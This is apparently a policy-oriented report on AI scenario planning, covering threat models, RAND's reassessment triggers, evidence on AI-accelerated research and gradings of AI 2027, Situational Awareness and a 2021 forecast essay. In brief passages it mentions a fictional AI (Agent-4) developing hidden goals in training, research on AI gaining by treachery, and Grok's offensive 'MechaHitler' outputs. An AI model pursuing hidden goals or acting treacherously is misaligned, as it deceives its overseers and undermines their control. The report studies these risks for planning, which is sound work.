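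Some methods include, from the start, the points where a policy could act. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, describes a model by Clarke and colleagues that maps how 26 factors affect the risk of an AI catastrophe. A planner can enter a policy as a change to one factor and follow its effects. Convergence Analysis considers the model fragile because a simple causal diagram is unlikely to capture something so complex and unprecedented.

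### A country that doesn't respond

The Government Office for Science leaves new UK policy out of its five scenarios so that departments can test their own. If the Take-Off scenario already included a national retraining programme, the ministry couldn't tell what its own fund would add.

The drawback is that Britain doesn't respond to events in any of the scenarios. Even in Take-Off, with its mass unemployment and protests, the government introduces no new policies, though the United States brings its leading AI companies into a public-private partnership and China nationalises its AI sector. The British part of the scenarios is a useful baseline for measuring a policy's effect, but a poor guide to what Britain would be like in 2030.

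The rule also causes a problem when several departments use the same scenarios, as the Government Office for Science hopes they will. Each department tests its plan as if the others will do nothing. The labour ministry might plan to retrain clerks for hospital administration while the health department plans to automate it. Both plans could pass when tested separately but fail when carried out together.

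Employers would react to the fund as well. If the state pays for retraining, an insurer may find it easier to dismiss clerks, because the union has less reason to strike. To allow for this, the ministry can write each scenario twice, with and without the fund, changing only what the fund would affect. The office raises the same issue in its guidance by asking users whether their proposal would make some scenarios more likely.

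The guidance also recommends *backcasting*, which works back from a chosen future as normative scenarios do, and testing a plan against shocks. A shock may be a policy that fails, a trend that stops or an event nobody expected. For the retraining fund, it might be that colleges can't find enough teachers.

### Threat models and theories of victory

Convergence Analysis proposes a different standard for judging strategies to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction, permanent disempowerment or a lasting dystopia. A *threat model* describes such a catastrophe and the events that lead directly to it. A *theory of victory* describes how people avoid one. For each scenario, strategists then ask whether a strategy would prevent the events in the threat model or help people carry out the theory of victory.

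Both descriptions include a route, so they require at least part of a mechanism, unlike a score from 0 to 10. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, for example, better security at OpenBrain would prevent the theft of Agent-2 but would not stop Agent-4 from developing hidden goals in training.

Convergence Analysis lists several difficulties with threat models. Nobody has settled which of them are both plausible and existential. A huge cyberattack, for example, would be terrible, but humanity would recover. Strategists can't ignore smaller disasters, because these can raise or lower the larger risk. Misinformation might weaken a society's ability to handle other threats, while a serious accident might frighten governments into acting. And the strategy that most reduces the risk from AI may not be the best one overall, since AI could also help people deal with other existential risks.

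Theories of victory may be more useful, because a strategy is easier to design when it aims for one outcome than when it has to avoid many. But researchers have done much less work on them, and some of these theories apply only in certain scenarios. For example, a plan that relies on AI safety being technically easy won't help if it turns out to be hard.

Convergence Analysis also wants a theory of victory to be sustainable, meaning that the risk of catastrophe should keep falling. A constant 1% risk each year adds up to about 63% over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth of its value each year, the total would stay below 10% indefinitely. A sustainable plan may be harder to carry out at first, so the group accepts that a more achievable one could be worth pursuing to gain time.

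It also warns against testing a strategy on one uncertainty at a time, as Hua and Belfield did in a study of European competition law because their five factors produced 486 combinations. This can mislead, since someone might prefer human-level AI to arrive in 20 years rather than five, but prefer the earlier date if making AI safe proves easy.

### Choosing a trigger

Sarma and colleagues advise officials to use forecasts to build scenarios instead of planning around a single date. In their RAND study, they draw a comparison to defence planning, and they likewise want agencies to have a response ready in case very capable AI arrives early.

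They also recommend conditional questions, which ask how a forecast changes with a decision. The ministry could ask forecasters how many clerks will be out of work in 2030 with a large fund, and how many without one. It needs the difference between the two answers for its table of scores. However, the ministry will either set up the fund or not, so it can only ever check one of the answers against what happens.

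Their third recommendation is to tie reassessment to observable indicators that suit each kind of policy. Security measures should respond to capabilities demonstrated before a model is released, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Support for research should continue regardless of forecasts. Labour policy can respond to visible effects such as job losses and falling wages.

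Waiting for job losses is risky if the response is slow, and Sarma and colleagues say that retraining capacity and better unemployment insurance take years to prepare. Suppose the fund takes 18 months to expand, and dismissals peak a year after they start to rise. If the ministry began expanding the fund at the first rise, the new retraining places would open six months after the peak. If it had already passed the law and agreed terms with colleges, expansion might take six months, and the same trigger would be early enough.

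Sarma and colleagues don't think indicators should automatically trigger a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to challenge it for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, people dispute their meaning when AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances. This is good advice for broad strategy, but it is less convincing for narrow measures where delay is harmful and the indicator closely tracks the harm. For example, spending on unemployment benefit already rises automatically when people lose their jobs.

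### Has AI reached RAND's triggers?

The RAND study gives two examples of events that should make planners revise scenarios in which advanced AI arrives late. One is AI that can complete several-week software projects on its own. The other is AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research.

For much of 2026, the best-known measure could not have shown whether AI had reached the first. Two weeks of full-time work is 80 hours, and from May METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. METR reported in January that it had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated how long the rest would take. It added longer tasks in November. Naam cites an estimate, based on Anthropic's internal capability index, that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

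A model with a 40-hour horizon should succeed on some 80-hour tasks, though on fewer than half. AI has probably reached the first trigger if a few successes on well-defined projects are enough, but it is a long way off if the trigger means reliable work on a company's ordinary projects. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. These lengths aren't fully comparable with METR's, because METR times people who are new to a project, and an experienced employee may be several times faster. But that difference is much smaller than the one between minutes and tens of hours.

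The second trigger is just as ambiguous, because "50% of research" could mean the share of tasks or the share of working hours. Suppose a laboratory has 80 one-hour tasks and 20 ten-hour tasks. If AI does all the short tasks and none of the long ones, it has automated 80% of the tasks but only 29% of the hours.

The speed of progress doesn't show whether AI has reached the second trigger. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. That could mean that AI does half the work, or that it helps people do every task in half the time without fully automating any of them. Anthropic's staff told METR that the gains came mainly from assistance. OpenAI, whose agents still fail at most research tasks of two to eight hours, says people remain central. This evidence suggests that AI probably hasn't reached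 the trigger yet, but it may soon. Mowshowitz also quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027.

Anthropic's safety policy has a similar trigger, which applies when AI-assisted research doubles the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, in its document on Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other about the company's direction. Days before these statements, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's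 Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

Measurement error makes it hard to tell whether such a threshold has been crossed. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were as low as 1.3 times or as high as three times, a range that includes the threshold of two. The policy also depends on what causes the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, while METR attributes most of it to AI. The cause matters to a planner because an acceleration that depends on spending will fade when budgets stop growing, while one that comes from AI could reinforce itself.

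This evidence is enough for RAND's triggers, which only call for planners to reconsider their assumptions. That takes little effort, and a ministry that still relies on scenarios with late arrival dates should do it now. A trigger that releases money needs more exact wording. The labour ministry could expand its fund when official figures show that insurers' vacancies for claims clerks have stayed 30% below their December 2026 level for two quarters. It could approve courses and book teachers after a smaller fall, so that a false alarm at that stage wastes some preparation but not the whole fund.

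## How published AI scenarios compare with events

A trigger tests one condition at a time, so to judge a whole scenario, someone has to split it into separate claims and check each one once its date has passed. Readers and authors have done this for three well-known AI scenarios: Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. All three have scored fairly well so far, but the scores depend a good deal on who lists the claims and how they combine the results.

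### The 2021 essay

Jonny Spicer's *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) covers the essay's first three years. Spicer picked out 35 statements he considered predictions and rated each for correctness and difficulty. He spent about an hour, relying mostly on intuition and doing a quick search where he was unsure.

| Spicer's verdict | Claims about 2022 | Claims about 2023 | Claims about 2024 | All three years |
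|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |

The last column corrects an adding error in Spicer's totals. The share of correct claims fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third, as one would expect when each year builds on guesses about the year before. Spicer gives the average mark for correctness as 1.43 out of 2, but the marks in his table average 1.34. On the same scale, the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov scored 0.82 in an earlier study, but he was predicting 36 years ahead on average.

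The essay did better on some subjects than on others. The table combines Spicer's marks with what Kokotajlo told Collier in 2026.

| Subject | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | By 2023, AI earns back its training costs within a year or so | Correct |
| Chip controls | The United States and China fight over chip restrictions in 2024 | The fight began in 2022 |
| Chip supply | New factories ease the shortage in 2024 | The shortage got worse, and most of the new factories were late |
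| Users | Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots in 2026 | Kokotajlo now puts the number in the billions |
| Safety research | Researchers contrive situations in which AI could gain by treachery, then argue about the results | This happened often in 2025 |
| Propaganda | AI persuasion and censorship split the internet by 2026 | Little visible sign of either |

Spicer noticed technical claims were generally more accurate than claims about society. Kokotajlo's miss on propaganda is a good example, because he still thinks the technology could do what he described. In 2021 he thought technology companies were using their moderation rules to favour the left. He expected them to do the same with AI, and their opponents to build separate networks in response. Instead, most companies stopped taking sides so openly, and some came to support Donald Trump. Kokotajlo had assumed, without saying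 so, that the companies' politics would not change. He also isn't sure how far off he was, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. He thinks the effect could be as large as he predicted or close to nothing.

Graders can disagree about a single sentence. The essay predicted no "substantially bigger" models in 2024. Spicer lists this among its most impressive predictions, but Collier counted it as one that didn't come true, because developers did train some bigger models that year. Kokotajlo agreed with Collier.

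### AI 2027 at two-thirds speed

AI 2027 contains far more numbers, which allowed a different measure. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated how fast each quantity was moving compared with the scenario. A pace of 100% means that events are on schedule, and 50% means that they are taking twice as long. In February 2026 the overall pace was about 65%.

| Measure | AI 2027 | Reality |
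|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing faults in real software), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The SWE-bench forecast missed by more than the final score suggests. The best score was already 72% when the story began, so the scenario forecast a rise of 13 points, and the actual rise was 2.5. Respondents to a survey about 2025 were also too optimistic. They expected a best score of 88% by the end of the year, and the actual figure was 81%.

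For time horizons, the result depends on which curve is treated as the prediction. Measured at an 80% success rate, AI progressed at 104% of the pace in a central run of the April 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace on the published graph, which contained an error.

Weighting matters almost as much. When the authors averaged the predictions within each category before combining the categories, they got 58% to 66%, depending on the method. When they averaged the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. These figures are higher because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. As an invented example, suppose those seven had a pace of 100% and the other eight, split evenly among four categories, had a pace of 50%. The average over predictions would be 73%, while the average over the five categories would be 60%.

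The AI Futures Project prefers to weight by category because its main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power. An older forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra supports that choice, because she got the dates badly wrong despite more or less foreseeing the boom in data centres. As a reader of the grading post pointed out, she had estimated progress in algorithms at 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%.

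The speed-up that AI gives to software research received the lowest score, a pace of 17%. In the spring, the newsletter Second Thoughts took this to mean that the speed-up had reached only 17% of its predicted level. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that they had mainly revised their estimate of the starting point. Suppose they had expected AI to make research 1.3 times as fast in April 2025 and 1.5 times as fast by December, but now believe that the true figures were 1.1 and 1.3. The speed-up would have risen by 0.2, as predicted, but comparing December's 1.3 with the original April figure of 1.3 would show no progress.

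They marked the descriptive passages more generously and considered most of them on schedule. Some were easy to get right, as the authors acknowledge. Their account of how companies train chatbots, for instance, was already true when they published it. Others are hard to mark. AI 2027 predicted that models in normal use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, unless users provoked them. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had asked and partly unprompted.

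### Later counts

The AI Futures Project graded the story again in August 2026 and put the pace at 70% to 90%. Events may have sped up, but the project had also changed which predictions it graded. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had done badly, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly done well. It isn't clear whether the two changes together raised or lowered the result.

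The AI 2027 team thought the scenario's early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", had been accurate, but that its account of mid-2026 was less so. In that account, China's government brings its AI researchers together and makes computing power a priority. The team had seen no sign of this, although they still considered their figures for China's lag and its share of computing power about right. They also doubted that any leading company had security as good as that of OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional AI company, was supposed to be by then.

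Their largest numerical error was in predicting public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen showed no increase in how important people thought AI was. They suspect they picked a poor measure, since AI seems much more prominent than it was a year earlier. Public attention matters for the rest of the story, where public anger helps create the committee that decides whether to keep using Agent-4.

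Someone with no connection to the authors runs a tracker of 53 predictions from AI 2027, using AI agents to gather the evidence and approving each change by hand. By April 2026, the tracker listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable.

| Counting as successes | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed only | All 53 | 26% |
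| Confirmed, ahead or on track | All 53 | 51% |
| Confirmed, ahead or on track | The 44 that are testable | 61% |
| Confirmed, ahead or on track | The 31 that are testable and not merely emerging | 87% |

The tracker's owner uses the second row. A critic of AI 2027 could quote the first row, and a supporter the last, without changing any of the verdicts.

### Dates that moved both ways

Kokotajlo and Lifland also kept revising when they expected the main events. Except in the last row, the table gives the dates by which they thought each milestone had a 50% chance of happening. Most of the dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) and the updates that followed it. "AGI" means AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. "Coding" means that a leading company would rather lay off its programmers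 than stop using AI to program. "Research" means that such a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Coding | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Coding | Mid-2028 | About mid-2030 |
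| August 2026 | Coding | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Research | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

During 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecast dates later. Progress had been slightly slower than Kokotajlo expected, and the team had found mistakes in its model. Lifland also took account of a METR experiment in which open-source programmers took longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI.

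In November 2025 the AI researcher Gary Marcus treated the shift to later forecasts as settling the question. He wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in 2027 and that the United States had built its policy on a fantasy. Several newspapers then exaggerated the shift by comparing the new medians with 2027, which had been the single most likely year. Kokotajlo's median had already been 2028 when the scenario came out.

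Within months, the forecast dates began to move earlier. One main reason for the change in April 2026, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), was that time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed the most cautious estimate to AI 2027, moved its own date for superhuman programming from 2032 to 2031.

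The sharpest change came on 10 November. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that AI would replace the best human researchers before 2029. The November update said this would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot, a view all its authors shared. It put the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Four simple extrapolations of different trends gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 for AI replacing the best researchers.

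METR's report on Anthropic influenced Lifland and colleagues most. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration there, and the team used this to derive the 1.7-fold speed-up described earlier. AI 2027 reaches that level about five months later. The report also surprised others. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

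Much now depends on one report that outsiders can't fully check. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself cautions that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth may have been unusually slow in the years it used for comparison. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries a statement from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepted that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster.

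The November estimate also does not fit well with the grading from August. If events move at 75% of the story's pace, the 19 months from April 2025 to November 2026 cover about 14 months of the story. Reality would then have reached only the story's June 2026, five months behind. Measured by the speed-up from AI, however, reality is five months ahead. Both figures could be right, but a single number for the pace hides the difference between them.

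Marcus's argument is weak because a change in an author's forecast isn't an event in the world. The later dates given in 2025 didn't refute AI 2027, and the earlier ones given in November don't confirm it. The medians also don't show how unsure the authors were. In August, Lifland's 80% range for automated coding ran from June 2027 to October 2070 (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

### Situational Awareness after two years

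Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It predicted AGI by 2027, enormous investment in computing power, a race between the United States and China, and an official US project to build AGI by 2027 or 2028. Two people graded its predictions in 2026. The first, in March, left most of the work to AI. Claude checked the claims against evidence from the web, and Gemini criticised the results. The second person, mid-year, also relied heavily on Claude but chose the framing and took responsibility for the verdicts.

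The second evaluation covered eight predictions and found three on track, one wrong, two still open and two too early to judge. Investment had grown faster than Aschenbrenner expected. Computing power and algorithms together were improving at roughly the tenfold yearly rate he had projected. One open prediction was that AGI would arrive by 2027, and the evidence from Anthropic has since made that look more likely.

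Aschenbrenner wrongly predicted that open models, which anyone can download, would fade because the leading American companies would keep their algorithms secret and so gain a lasting advantage. By mid-2026 the best open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen were only three to six months behind the leading closed ones, and cost far less to use. Some of this progress may come from training on American models' answers, but DeepSeek had also made real improvements of its own.

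One reader objected that the best models are still closed, and on that narrow reading Aschenbrenner was right. The grader chose the broader reading because the essay's main policy advice, to lock down the laboratories, depends on secrecy denying rivals the technology, and a lead of a few months only delays them. The grader also said in advance, as few others have, that the verdict would change if the gap exceeded 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

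The March evaluation had identified a different claim as the clearest miss, Aschenbrenner's forecast that AI revenue would reach a yearly rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. The highest estimate in March was $60 billion. A reader made the reasonable point that being off by less than a factor of two with three months left wasn't so bad.

### The right result by another route

All these grades show only whether an event in a scenario happened. A planner who wants to influence events also needs to know whether it happened for the reason the scenario gave, so the next table grades the event and the reason separately.

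| Predicted result | Did it arrive? | By what route? |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes good at hacking (AI 2027) | Yes | The predicted one, as a side effect of learning to program |
| AI agents (2021 essay) | Yes, on time | Training on programming and mathematics, not games |
| Separate online worlds for left and right (2021 essay) | Partly | Politics and the sale of Twitter, with little help from AI |
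| Officials turn against people concerned with AI safety (AI 2027) | In another form, and early | A dispute over the terms of a contract |
| AI noticeably speeds up AI research (AI 2027) | Yes, at Anthropic, and early | Mostly by assisting people, with far less autonomy than the story expected |
| Open models fall behind (*Situational Awareness*) | No | Secrecy did not keep rivals from catching up |

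Hacking is the best example of why a scenario should state what drives change. AI 2027 explained that the training that taught Agent-1 to program and browse the web would also make it good at hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. FutureSearch points out that the company attributed this to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy, much as AI 2027 had. A security agency that believed this explanation in 2025 would have expected AI to get better at hacking whenever it got better at programming, even if nobody set out to train it to hack.

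The timing is harder to explain. The owner of the 53-prediction tracker noticed that dangers were appearing earlier than predicted, even though the abilities that were supposed to produce them were late. In April 2026, Mythos could already do things that AI 2027 first attributes to Agent-2 in early 2027, yet scores on programming tests had been behind schedule. Either those tests were a poor measure of programming skill, or hacking requires less of that skill than AI 2027 assumes.

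Kokotajlo was right about how AI agents would develop in general but wrong in detail. As he expected, developers combined language models with the trial-and-error training behind game-playing programs, but they did so without the games. Meta's program Cicero played the negotiation game Diplomacy well in 2022, three years earlier than in his scenario, but useful agents didn't develop from it as he had expected.

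FutureSearch also sees the same political logic in an episode from AI 2027 and a real dispute between Anthropic and the US government. In AI 2027, "AI safety sympathizers" are sidelined or dismissed in May 2027 because people fear they will leak secrets. In February 2026 the US Defense Secretary declared all of Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain after it refused to drop certain limits on the use of its models, and a federal judge blocked the decision. Under strict grading, the prediction would not yet count as fulfilled, since it is about staff inside a laboratory and the real dispute was between a company and its customer. The dispute also began before AI could replace any company's programmers. If such conflicts can arise without very powerful AI, they could come early in a slow scenario as well as in a fast one.

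Research speed matters most for the rest of AI 2027 and is the hardest case to judge. On the original time-horizon curve, AI would by now be completing tasks that take people months. Naam compares this with agents at OpenAI and Google, which reliably complete tasks of a few minutes, and concludes that the curve is more than 100 times too high for real work. Specialists' greater speed explains at most a factor of ten of this gap. Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures, so its agents may be better than its rivals'.

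If current AI agents are far less capable than those in the scenario, the speed-up came before its supposed cause, apparently from people using AI as an assistant. The later stages could then need less autonomy than the scenario assumes, and come sooner. Progress could also level off once the work that only people can do becomes the bottleneck. A score of "five months ahead" is consistent with both possibilities.

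### Why the grades are hard to trust

Many of the graders assessed their own work or a colleague's. Lifland and Kokotajlo chose which of their predictions to count after they knew the results, though they graded themselves harshly on research speed. The outside graders were not fully independent either. Spicer changed several marks after showing a draft to Lifland, FutureSearch helped produce the forecasts behind AI 2027, and the 53-prediction tracker uses the authors' grading as a reference.

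A bigger problem is that people went back to the 2021 essay partly because it had turned out well, and nobody grades the forgotten scenarios from that year. If 50 people each wrote a scenario with a 5% chance of looking this accurate by luck, the chance that at least one would is 92%. AI 2027 is better evidence in this respect because it was famous before anyone knew how it would turn out.

A loosely worded prediction can be judged right or wrong depending on how it is read. Lifland and Kokotajlo had predicted that companies would update models "frequently", and they marked this as correct. One reader had taken "frequently" to mean every day or week and gave the prediction a B or B-minus. Another reader asked the AI Futures Project when OpenBrain was supposed to have released its first models, because the story and a graph seemed to give different dates. The count of predictions can also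 change. When Spicer had a language model search the 2021 essay, it found two that he had missed.

A strict deadline makes a prediction easier to check, but it also means that a prediction that comes true late is counted as wrong. The State of AI Report, an annual review run by investors, scores its own predictions after a year. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. It scored the prediction as wrong in 2024, but the prediction later came true. The report's editors defend the rule because a prediction with no deadline can never fail. For a planner, though, expecting a change a year too early is a very different mistake from being wrong about its direction.

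The lists also contain fewer separate tests than they appear to. One investment boom can make a dozen predictions about computing power, revenue and company valuations come true together. The scenarios are not fully independent either, since Kokotajlo wrote or co-wrote two of the three, and *Situational Awareness* and AI 2027 both expected an all-out Chinese effort that hadn't appeared by the middle of 2026. Nobody has yet been able to grade the most important claims. Everything graded so far comes from the part of AI 2027 in which existing trends continue, and a reader of the grading post noted that benchmark scores get precise grades while claims about whether a model is aligned get none.

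Scenarios that only describe an end state are even harder to compare with events, and planners have no agreed way to grade them. The British government's five scenarios for 2030 can't all come true, so it would make little sense to mark four of them as failures. A grader could instead check whether the real 2030 falls within the scenarios' range of scores on each axis. But if a set includes both the lowest score, 1, and the highest, 5, any outcome on that axis will fall within the range. The check also ignores combinations. If AI in 2030 is extremely capable but hardly anyone uses it, the 2026 set would pass on both axes, although none of its five scenarios combines those outcomes.

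## Does scenario work improve judgement, and what makes a scenario good?

A scenario can turn out wrong and still help people decide well, so comparing it with events measures only part of its value. Planners usually defend the method with success stories. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was the energy company Enron. Its managers had considered scenarios in which they couldn't rely on Enron for growth and had reduced their dependence on it, so the credit union survived Enron's collapse in 2001. That same year, the delivery company UPS bought Mail Boxes Etc., a chain of more than 3,500 shops, largely because of a scenario about a deregulated global market.

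Neither story shows what the managers would have done without scenarios, and companies rarely publicise an exercise that achieved nothing. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* dismisses such accounts as very weak evidence, because they don't show the method's limits or what produces its effects. Experiments can supply the missing comparison, but few exist. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) searched the literature and found only three experiments that had tested managerial judgement, all on students.

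### Wider ranges and firmer beliefs

People tend to be too sure of their forecasts, and planners hope that seeing several futures will correct this. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple scenario development*, tested the idea in two experiments. Business students picked strategic issues, estimated quantities such as a profit margin or a market share, and gave a range around each estimate. They gave wider ranges after working with scenarios. But the experiments had no control group of similar students who didn't use scenarios, so the ranges might have widened because the students had thought about the question for longer.

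In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996), 186 psychology students read two scenarios, one, or none, then forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate over the next fifty years. Students who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than the control group, who read none. Students who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

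Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results disagree because of the control group or because the business students knew more about their subject. The two experiments may also have measured different things. Kuhn and Sniezek distinguish confidence, the belief that a forecast is right, from uncertainty, the range of values a person considers possible. According to Frith and Tapinos's *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis* (2020), Kuhn and Sniezek found no fall in confidence but argue that conflicting information increases uncertainty.

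Reading scenarios can make the same person consider a wider range of outcomes and trust her best guess more. Suppose a labour ministry official expects insurers to cut 20% of their claims clerks, and thinks anything from 15% to 25% is possible. After reading two scenarios, she still expects 20% but now allows for anything from 5% to 45%. She also feels she understands the subject better, so she trusts her 20% more. She would appear less sure by Schoemaker's measure but surer by a confidence rating. If she then uses only the 20% figure in a budget, the wider range won't have helped her.

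Seeing opposite scenarios can also distort people's forecasts. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports two experiments in which people made forecasts based on a best-case or worst-case scenario. Those who had also seen the opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts and were more confident in them, although seeing a gloomy scenario is no reason to expect a better outcome under a cheerful one. A ministry could limit this effect by having officials work out what each scenario implies before they see the next.

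Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, studied a different error, *framing bias*, in which people often choose differently when the same facts are presented as gains or as losses. For example, officials may prefer a retraining fund that "finds work for 600 of 1,000 clerks" to one that "leaves 400 of 1,000 without work". In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved the quality of decisions, as rated by the students themselves, more than traditional strategy tools did. Comparing scenarios with another tool is a harder test than comparing them with nothing, but people who have worked hard on a decision may overrate it.

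*The effects of scenario planning on perceptions of organizational agility*, however, reports a quasi-experiment, a study that compares results without assigning people to groups at random. Participants' ratings of their organisation's agility did not change significantly after scenario planning.

### Experts and thirty-year investments

Phadnis and colleagues tested people who work with long-term plans. They ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies that wanted advice on investments such as roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. Participants included company executives, consultants and government planners. A few days before each of the first two workshops, the experts said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The organisers sorted them by type of employer, then assigned them to scenarios at random. Each group discussed one scenario,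 and its members answered the same questions again. The groups then compared their conclusions, and everyone answered a third time.

Experts at a port judged 15 investments before and after the workshop. Their average confidence was 81% both times, but 69% of the individual judgements changed, some becoming firmer and others weaker. At a state transport department, 55% of judgements changed, again with no clear overall shift in confidence.

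Some of these changes may be random. People can answer the same question differently a few days later for no particular reason, and there was no control group because the agencies wanted everyone's advice. The port also used a finer scale, which would show smaller fluctuations.

When port experts changed their minds about an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were in the investment's favour. When the group had found the investment wasteful, 69% of the changes were against it. Changed judgements overall split almost evenly, 47% to 53%, so random fluctuation can't explain this pattern. The scenarios or the discussions about them had influenced the experts, although each expert's own vote helped decide what counted as useful.

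After a single scenario, experts changed just over a third of the judgements they had called certain, compared with about three quarters of the others. This may be partly because experts who are already certain can't become more confident when a scenario supports their judgement. Scenarios may also have the least effect on the people whose confidence they are meant to shake.

In the third workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts chose among four ways of investing in each of 13 types of infrastructure.

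| Way of investing | Chosen before the workshop | Chosen after it |
|---|---|---|
| Build specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| Second option | 15% | 15% |
| Third option | 12% | 23% |
| Set aside money for that type of infrastructure (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

The shift towards flexibility is probably the most useful finding for planners, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The analysis treated 351 answers as independent, although they came from only 27 people, and anyone who comes to value flexibility will probably choose it several times. The questionnaire also identified which options were more flexible.

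A flexible plan is not always better, either. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that many experts kept to specific projects because American infrastructure was in such poor condition that it needed work in any future. Similarly, the labour ministry's expanding fund costs more than a small fund if progress turns out to be slow.

### Do companies that use scenarios perform better?

A field study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) found that companies using scenario planning grew faster and earned higher profits and returns on capital. Phadnis and colleagues point out that this can't show that scenarios caused the success, because strong companies may be more likely to use them.

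An invented example shows how large a gap this could create. Suppose 100 strong companies grow by 8% a year and 100 weak ones by 2%, and scenarios have no effect. Strong companies can afford planners, so 60 of them use scenarios, compared with 20 weak ones. The 80 users then grow by 6.5% on average and the other 120 companies by 4%. A researcher who saw only those averages might credit scenarios with 2.5 percentage points of growth.

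A better study would follow companies from before they adopted scenarios and compare them with similar companies that didn't. Such data is hard to collect because companies seldom publish how they plan. Even with good data, luck and competitors affect profits so much that a modest benefit from planning might not show.

### When every future seems likely

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that imagining futures in detail can make experts' probability estimates worse. As they worked through how each outcome might come about, they judged it more likely, until their estimates for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%.

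This mostly affected open-minded experts, who were generally the better forecasters. In its summary of Tetlock's book, the investment research site CXO Advisory lists this confusion as the danger of open-mindedness. Tetlock called these experts foxes and contrasted them with hedgehogs, who interpret everything through one big idea. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that when events surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by only 19%. Their readiness to take alternatives seriously may also make foxes easier to persuade with a good story.

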